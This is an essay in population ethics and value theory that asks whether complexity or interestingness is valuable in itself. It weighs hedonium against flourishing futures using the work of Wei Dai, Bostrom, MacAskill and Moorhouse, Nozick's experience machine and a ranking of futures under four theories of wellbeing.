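*God Mode is Boring*, a LessWrong essay, does treat being interesting as a value in its own right. It compares two worlds. The Pod contains a hundred thousand monks in permanent bliss. Galactic Westeros contains trillions of people, with great art, love affairs and political intrigue, but also slavery and misery, so the average life is only slightly good. According to the essay, the Pod is boring, so most people would prefer Galactic Westeros to exist, even if they wouldn't choose to live there.

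The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interest, because the populations differ so much in size. Suppose each monk has a welfare of 1,000, and a trillion people in Galactic Westeros have an average of 0.01. The Pod's total is 100 million and Galactic Westeros's is 10 billion. Someone who simply adds up welfare would prefer Galactic Westeros too, however dull it was. And people who want a world to exist but wouldn't live in it may be thinking of it as a story, which isn't how the slaves would experience it.

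The essay acknowledges much of this. It says a person being tortured doesn't care how creative the torturer is, and that interestingness "is no permission slip for cruelty". Its author also asked ChatGPT for a rebuttal in the style of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The rebuttal was that "interestingness" is a flattering name for several familiar preferences, such as curiosity, play and a taste for stories, and the author conceded most of it.

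### Whether people measure complexity when they judge

Perhaps readers confuse complexity with value because their moral intuitions respond to complexity. Dmytry proposed this in *complexity based moral values*, and he offered evidence beyond his comparison of rich happiness with a wire and a battery. For example, people are more reluctant to eat animals with complex behavior. He also pointed out that two strings with little in common are together roughly as complex as the sum of their separate complexities, while two identical strings are hardly more complex than one. This would explain why two different people seem to count for twice as much as one, while an exact copy of somebody seems to add little.

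The reply that people want happiness for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple, still seems right, and the discussion that followed strengthens it. A commenter asked Dmytry whether he would take a pill that made his happiness depend on some arbitrary calculation, more complex than whatever determines it now. Dmytry answered that such calculations are usually simple, and that enjoying the hard work of cracking codes would be quite respectable. But even if the calculation were as complicated as Dmytry liked, there would still be no reason to take the pill.

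The commenter also suspected that Dmytry's measure counted only the information he found interesting. Dmytry agreed that random noise isn't complex in his sense, and joked that maximizing the ordinary kind of complexity would mean heating a person to the highest possible temperature or throwing them into a black hole. If the measure leaves out whatever doesn't interest us, it isn't surprising that we value what scores well on it.

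Dmytry suggested that what matters may be how detailed our mental picture of something is. We picture strangers abstractly and so care less about them. That is plausible psychology, but a stranger's toothache hurts just as much however little we know about the stranger, so judging by complexity would mislead us here.

The other good reply said that complexity, like consistency, is a result of getting things right and not something to strive for. Dmytry responded that mathematics consists of consistent beliefs and is extremely useful. It is, but mathematicians can only use consistency to work out what follows from their assumptions, and someone can reason perfectly from a false assumption.

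### Wei Dai's doubts about boredom

In his 2009 post *Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity*, Wei Dai questioned whether we should trust our dislike of repetition. He asked how much people would pay to see a typical movie once or 100 times, and how much they would pay to save one stranger or 100 strangers. In both cases, most people would pay far less than 100 times as much for the larger number. We call the first response boredom and the second scope insensitivity. Yudkowsky treats scope insensitivity as an obvious error and boredom as a gift from evolution to treasure. Dai warned that the arguments for counting every life in full had better not apply equally well to boredom. He later cited the post in *Wei Dai's Shortform* as an example of pointing out where Yudkowsky hadn't been careful enough.

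The comparison suggests that a repetitive galaxy may seem bad partly because our imagination is limited. A billion blissful brains hardly seem better to us than a thousand, but this may be the same failure of imagination that makes 100 strangers seem hardly more important than one.

One reply is that the hundredth viewing is worse because the same person remembers the other ninety-nine, while strangers don't remember each other's rescues. As a commenter noted, the equivalent of seeing one movie 100 times is saving one person 100 times. This is a good reason to treat movies and lives differently, but it doesn't support the case against a galaxy of copies, since each copy, like Kent's Alices, has the experience for the first time. Even a single mind that replays one experience forever loses no pleasure if it can't get bored.

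Dai didn't want to abolish boredom. He gave the example of a music lover who wishes a favorite piece still affected them as it did the first time, and who might gladly remove that boredom. But he warned that people who removed some boredoms and kept others might end up doing the one thing that never bored them, over and over. He expected that after careful thought people would reduce some of their boredoms without eliminating them. In a discussion of *Against Against Boredom*, one participant was open to removing boredom someday, but only after people understood all the consequences.

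In 2011 Dai raised a broader doubt, that some of the complexity of the desires evolution gave people might not be part of their real values. Perhaps those are the values they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after thinking everything through and resolving the conflicts, and some of the complexity might not survive this. Dai got bored, but he saw no clear reason to turn that tendency into a value. The only explanation he could find for disliking an easy, repetitive future was that he wanted to show he was someone who liked a challenge.

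One commenter thought that most people who say they want simple values would refuse to give up boredom or their sympathy for others. Another argued that human brains contain so much accidental detail that expecting it to reduce to a simple goal is like expecting all the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of the detail is surely irrelevant, such as the tendency of some people with Tourette's syndrome to curse at random. A third commenter thought that some values are self-reinforcing, since someone who wants varied experiences has a reason to go on wanting them. Another participant pointed out that false beliefs can be self-reinforcing too, which is no reason to keep them.

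None of these replies proves that a taste for novelty would survive reflection, though I would be surprised if it vanished for everyone. People who start with different intuitions may also reach different conclusions. Reflective equilibrium is Yudkowsky's own example of the kind of ethical theory his thesis depends on. If people stopped valuing novelty after careful thought, the greater complexity of their old values would be no reason to bring novelty back.

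### Asking who would be bored

Yudkowsky argues that a good future needs many particular things, including conscious beings who enjoy their lives, and that minds without human values probably wouldn't provide them. This thesis doesn't depend on complexity being good. Critics can reject the prediction about such minds, as Hanson does, or deny that a good future needs novelty. The careless version of the thesis is that a future is bad because it is dull and good if it is interesting enough.

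Asking who would be bored helps show which version somebody is defending. If a ruler forced people who love novelty to carve table legs forever, those people would be bored, and nearly everyone would count that as a harm. The monks in the Pod aren't bored. A visitor might be, but that would be an odd basis for judging the monks' lives. Peer isn't bored either. A critic of his life has to explain what he lacks and why he would be better off with it, and calling table legs an unworthy use of his intelligence does neither.

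## Stating an argument against simple futures that avoids the mistake

A critic of hedonium should be able to say what a blissful brain lacks, just as a critic of Peer's life should be able to say what Peer lacks. "Complexity" is a poor answer, but friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom may be good ones. The critic also needs an alternative to compare with hedonium, because most people would agree that a galaxy of bliss is better than a galaxy of bare rock. Suppose the alternative is a civilization of happy people who have friends, learn about the world, finish difficult projects and choose how to live. The argument then has five premises:

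1. The alternative contains moral patients.
2. Their lives go well for them.
3. Friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom are good for people in their own right, not only because people enjoy them.
4. Hedonium contains none of these goods.
5. The extra pleasure in hedonium doesn't make up for losing them.

If all five are true, the alternative is the better future.

### The case for and against each premise

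Premise 1 excludes the civilization with nobody in it. It is easy to accept if the alternative to hedonium consists of biological humans, and harder if it consists of software, which may feel nothing. Hedonium's reward circuits may also feel nothing, in which case it is an empty future too and can be rejected without the other premises. Someone who believes, as Moore did for a time, that unseen beauty has value can still accept premise 1, but would have to count the art in both futures as well as the lives.

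Premise 2 excludes the civilization full of suffering. How plausible the premise is depends on which alternative the critic chooses. Galactic Westeros would be a bad choice because it has slaves. *God Mode is Boring* also describes Pala, the island society in Aldous Huxley's last novel, where people are healthy and educated, have art and close relationships, and treat rock climbing as a spiritual discipline. Most people would agree that lives in Pala go well. Critics who want the argument to guide a real choice must also show that a civilization could build something like Pala on a large scale without causing great suffering.

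Hedonists reject premise 3. Everyday life provides little evidence about who is right, because the main theories of wellbeing now have similar practical implications. As Forethought points out, money, health and education help people on all of these theories, and the other goods people want usually make them happier too. The implications would be very different for a civilization that could design minds to have one of these goods without the others.

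Premise 4 is clearly true of friendship, since a blissful brain has nobody to be friends with and no memory of anyone. It is less clear for some other goods. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom suggests combining pleasure with "experience texture", such as the appreciation of beauty or the understanding of a truth. A single repeated state might contain that. A mind that spent eternity delighting in its understanding of one elegant proof would have a little knowledge as well as pleasure. But it would have no freedom, and no achievements either, because it never worked on the proof. Premise 4 is true because hedonium is so simple, not because it is repeated, since a galaxy filled with copies of one small town could contain all four goods.

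Premise 5 is the hardest to defend, because hedonium would contain so much pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human has 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster has 0.001. If only total pleasure matters, the oyster's life is as good as the human's if it lasts eight million years, and better if it lasts longer. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

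This supports premise 5 only a little. Few of us can imagine eight million years of anything, so we may not be taking the length seriously. The oyster's pleasure is also very faint, while the pleasure in hedonium is as intense as the available resources allow.

John Stuart Mill, who considered himself a hedonist, held that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are by nature more valuable than any amount of basic animal pleasure. His view would support premise 5. The usual objection is that if reading Shakespeare is a better pleasure for some reason other than being more pleasant, then something besides pleasantness has value. So anyone who uses Mill to defend premise 5 may have to give up hedonism.

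### Complexity as a result

Complexity appears in none of the five premises, but a future that satisfies them will contain a lot of it. Friends need memories, a way to communicate, and more than a moment together. People who achieve things need plans, obstacles and skills. A civilization with these goods will therefore contain intricate minds and relationships, and probably intricate institutions.

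We can check whether complexity contributes anything by adding a sixth premise, that the alternative is complex. The conclusion is no better supported than before. The sixth premise also can't replace premise 2, because without premise 2 the alternative might be a complex civilization whose people have friends and knowledge but are in constant agony.

The argument also supports only as much complexity as the goods require, so it doesn't rule out a galaxy of identical towns if each town has those goods. Critics who dislike that result need another premise about the value of variety.

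### Adding and multiplying the goods

Someone can accept the first four premises and still prefer hedonium. Suppose the same resources could produce either 1,000 units of pleasure as hedonium, or 100 units of pleasure and 200 units of the other goods in the alternative. A pluralist who adds these up gets 1,000 for hedonium and 300 for the alternative.

A pluralist who multiplies pleasure by the other goods gets 1,000 × 0 = 0 for hedonium and 100 × 200 = 20,000 for the alternative. A pluralist could instead add the goods but limit how much pleasure counts. If all the pleasure in a future can be worth at most 150, the alternative is worth 300 and hedonium 150. But then, once a galaxy has enough pleasure, making another person happy adds nothing. A limit within each life is easier to defend, but hedonium could still be worth more if it contained more minds. If pleasure alone can make a life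 worth at most 1 point and a full human life is worth 10, hedonium is still better when it fits more than ten minds into the resources one human needs.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how narrow a target a good future is under these ways of combining goods. They call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach, counting extinction as zero. A future falls short if it is worse than a fair coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that civilization is very unlikely to reach a mostly great future unless it deliberately aims for the best.

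Views that multiply factors together are fussy because one low factor makes the whole product low. Views that add up value can be just as fussy. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future has to use most of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies for almost exactly the most valuable thing. A perfect civilization that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

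Setting an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that one star system of very happy people gets us at least halfway to the limit, and that one star system of misery is equally bad. If we count good and bad things separately, a civilization spread over 10²² stars could lose more than half its value because of a single miserable system. The only kind of view MacAskill and Moorhouse find easygoing sets a low limit on the value humanity can add, and subtracts the bad from the good before applying that limit. They think this view has serious problems of its own.

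The claim that most futures miss nearly all the available value gives no reason to prefer an intricate future to a simple one, because the few futures that capture most of the value could be simple. For a hedonist who adds up pleasure, the best future is a universe full of hedonium, and hardly any other future comes close. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if only conscious experience matters, a future of striving, friendship and understanding might be a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported "happiness machines".

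*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can't represent futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors would be worse, because if happiness and freedom both scored −0.5, their product would be +0.25, and a future of miserable slaves would count as good. Pluralists who multiply values should therefore multiply only the goods, then subtract the suffering.

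### Comparing matched pairs

People often judge two futures that differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to know what they are responding to. *God Mode is Boring* comes close to avoiding this by sorting four worlds by how happy and how interesting they are. The Pod and Pala are both happy, but only Pala is interesting. But Pala also has relationships and learning, so someone who prefers it may care about those rather than how interesting it is.

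The two cases in a matched pair differ in only one way. For complexity, they could be two towns whose people are equally happy and have equally good friendships, knowledge, achievements and freedom. Beneath one town, a sealed machine runs an extremely complex calculation. Nobody knows it is there or will ever see the results, and it uses nothing the town needs. If you don't care which town exists, you don't value complexity for its own sake, at least of this kind. If you prefer the town with the machine because somebody might dig it up one day, you are valuing the knowledge it might provide, so the towns no longer differ only in complexity. If you still prefer that town after ruling this out, you probably do value complexity in itself.

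The next step is to compare a happy town with a miserable one that is equally complex. As with the free and enslaved societies, nearly everyone will prefer the happy one, so they must value something other than complexity. They may still value complexity as well, so we need both pairs.

Complexity might also be valuable only under certain conditions. You can test this by imagining the sealed machine beneath the miserable town, and then beneath a town that everyone has left. If the machine seems to improve only the happy town, you are treating complexity as valuable only when people's lives are already going well.

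A third pair tests premise 3. Two women are equally happy and have equally varied days. One has real friends, while the other spends her time with machines that imitate friends perfectly but feel nothing, and she never finds out. If the first woman seems better off, the reason can't be her happiness or the variety of her days.

It is hard to keep everything else equal when we imagine simpler and more complex lives. If we compare people who enjoy three kinds of music with people who enjoy three hundred, we tend to imagine that the second group has more fun. That would be a good reason to prefer the second group, but the reason would be their greater enjoyment rather than the variety of their music.

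### Five futures under four theories

The same approach works for whole theories. The table ranks five futures from best (1) to worst (5), with question marks for disputed ranks. We assume that hedonium contains far more pleasure than any of the others, and that the machines in the empty civilization feel nothing. The empty civilization, the varied suffering and the varied flourishing are equally complex. The last future repeats one flourishing life, along with the people that life needs, so each copy has real friends. This future has as many people as the varied flourishing, and they fare equally well.

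| | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | A list of several goods | Intrinsic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonium** | 1 | 3 (tied)? | 3? | 5? |
| **Empty industrial civilization** | 4 | 3 (tied)? | 4 | 1 (tied) |
| **Varied suffering** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 (tied) |
| **Varied flourishing** | 2 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| **One flourishing life repeated** | 2 (tied) | 1 (tied)? | 1 (tied)? | 4 |

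On the preference theory, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Hedonium has no value on this theory if the blissful brains want nothing. But if each brain wants its bliss to continue, every desire in the galaxy is satisfied, and hedonium may rank as the best future. The preference theory also has its own version of hedonium, a galaxy of tiny minds that each want only for a certain light to stay on, and whose lights never go out. Critics who give up hedonism for this theory may therefore still end up favoring a simple optimized future.

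The empty civilization also scores zero on the preference theory if a machine without feelings can't have preferences that count. If such machines can, the civilization's rank depends on how many of them achieve their goals.

On this theory, the repeated life is as good as varied flourishing unless people want to be unique. Suppose Alice would hate to be one of a billion copies, but she is one. Her wish is unfulfilled even if she never finds out about the others, because what matters is whether she gets what she wants, not whether she thinks she does.

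For someone who values several goods, hedonium ranks third if the values of those goods are multiplied together or if pleasure counts only up to a low limit. If the values are added, hedonium ranks first when it contains enough pleasure. The repeated life ranks below varied flourishing if variety is one of the goods, or if a discovery is worth less when a billion other Alices also make it.

Hedonium ranks last in the final column if we count kinds of things, but it might rank first if we use logical depth.

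Varied suffering ranks last under the first three theories, with no question marks. It ranks as high as varied flourishing only under intrinsic complexity. Critics who want to rank flourishing above hedonium, and hedonium above the other two complex futures, can get that order only from the column for several goods, and only if the goods aren't simply added together.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can accept everything so far and still favor hedonium. Without complexity, the case against hedonium depends on whether anything except pleasure is good for people in itself, and the hedonist says nothing is. On this view, friendship, knowledge and freedom are valuable because they have usually been the best ways to enjoy life, and we have learned to want them so strongly that their absence looks like a loss. But the brains in hedonium don't lack anything that would make them feel better.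 With the numbers above, choosing the alternative means giving up nine tenths of the pleasure the same resources could produce, to obtain things that, in the hedonist's view, matter only as sources of pleasure.

The reply also has some direct support, since it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it in any way. For example, a committed hermit who had devoted friends forced on him might be no better off.

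The best-known answer is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You could choose to plug in for life. Some people refuse because others depend on them, so the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) asks readers to imagine being the last person alive, with no duties to anyone. Most people still dislike the idea, mainly because they want to do things, not just experience doing them.

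Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine because they are afraid it will break, or because they prefer the life they are used to. People are much more willing to stay in the machine if you tell them they have been in it all along. Roger Crisp adds that caring about friends and projects for their own sake may be useful even if hedonism is true, because people who constantly try to maximize their pleasure tend to enjoy themselves less.

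Another version removes the influence of people's attachment to their present lives. One person has a happy and accomplished life in the real world. A machine records all her experiences and plays them to a second person, who has been in a tank since birth, and adds a small jolt of pleasure at the end. According to hedonism, the second person has the better life. Many people find that very hard to believe, though neither life is their own and nothing goes wrong with the machine.

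The two people's experiences are also equally rich and varied, apart from the jolt, so if the first life is better, it isn't because its experiences are more complex. The first person really has friends and accomplishes things, which premise 3 says is good for her. This makes the example much more useful to a critic of hedonium than a comparison between a rich life and a dull one.

However, it can't establish the critic's whole list. The Happier Lives Institute presents it as a reason to consider theories based on desires, and a desire theorist can say that the second person doesn't get what she wants. On that theory, friendship wouldn't benefit a being who had never wanted it.

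Pluralists can answer the case of the hermit by saying that friendship is good only for people who appreciate it. On this view, a good life needs both worthwhile things and enjoyment of them. This keeps much of hedonism's appeal, since nothing benefits people who are indifferent to it, while still treating real friendship as better than an equally pleasant illusion. Hedonists may complain that a list of goods is arbitrary, but a list with only pleasure on it also needs a defense, and the experience machine is a serious objection to it.

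A critic who wins this dispute still has to defend premise 5. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing", though he would add others to it. He suspects that people who look down on pleasure might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology could provide. But that wouldn't settle how much the other goods are worth, because people who try heroin sometimes change their minds about what matters too.

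### Interestingness as one of the goods

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" where machines can do everything better than people can, and asks what would still make life worth living. He considers whether interestingness should be on the list. If it should, a very long life could become less worth living as its interest runs out. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that a person might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare's works after a few decades of study, but that the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one from a century earlier. The number is presumably a joke at the expense of anyone horrified by Peer's hobby, since Peer had carved 162,329 table legs.

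Bostrom doubts that a civilization with nothing important left to discover would have to feel monotonous. He compares life there to a "living kaleidoscope", with fixed rules at one level and endless new patterns at another. But he expects objective interestingness to peak around the arrival of superintelligence and eventually to fall below its level at any time in human history, because people or machines will already have made the most important discoveries. If interestingness made a future good, civilization would be at its best during a few turbulent decades and then decline for billions of years, however happy everyone was. Bostrom observes that interesting times are often horrible to live through, and that an uneventful future can be a great place to live.

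An interesting life may be good for the person who lives it, so it can be listed with friendship and knowledge in premise 3. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* reports that the book also suggests people could find meaning by making the universe more interesting. That idea is close to the ethics of Vidal and Delahaye, and a spectacular war might make the universe more interesting. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of the book, says the reviewer finished it convinced that they were confused about which kind of interestingness to value.

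*God Mode is Boring* calls interestingness "a luxury good", which suggests that its value is conditional. We would also need to know how much pleasure is worth giving up for a more interesting life. Matthew Hammerton (2024), in another review titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, without defending a way to weigh these goods against each other. Critics of hedonium need one to support premise 5, whichever goods they list.

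### Signs that the mistake has returned

In a footnote that Bayesian Investor quotes, Bostrom mocks the wish to preserve predators for the sake of nature. He imagines visitors from an advanced civilization who want to protect Earth's psychopathic killers and death squads. They think it would be a tragedy to lose "this rich natural diversity" and have only "a monoculture of healthy, happy, well-fed people". Few real arguments are so obvious, but one has probably gone wrong in the same way if:

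- It praises a future as rich or diverse without saying whether anyone lives there.
- It would work just as well if everyone in that future were in agony.
- It calls a future dull, sterile or a monoculture but doesn't name anything the inhabitants lack.
- It compares varied, happy people with uniform, unhappy ones and gives variety the credit.
- "Complex" describes people's values in one sentence and the state of the world in the next.
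- It assumes that a future must be intricate because it is hard to reach.
- The future sounds best from the point of view of a tourist or a novelist.
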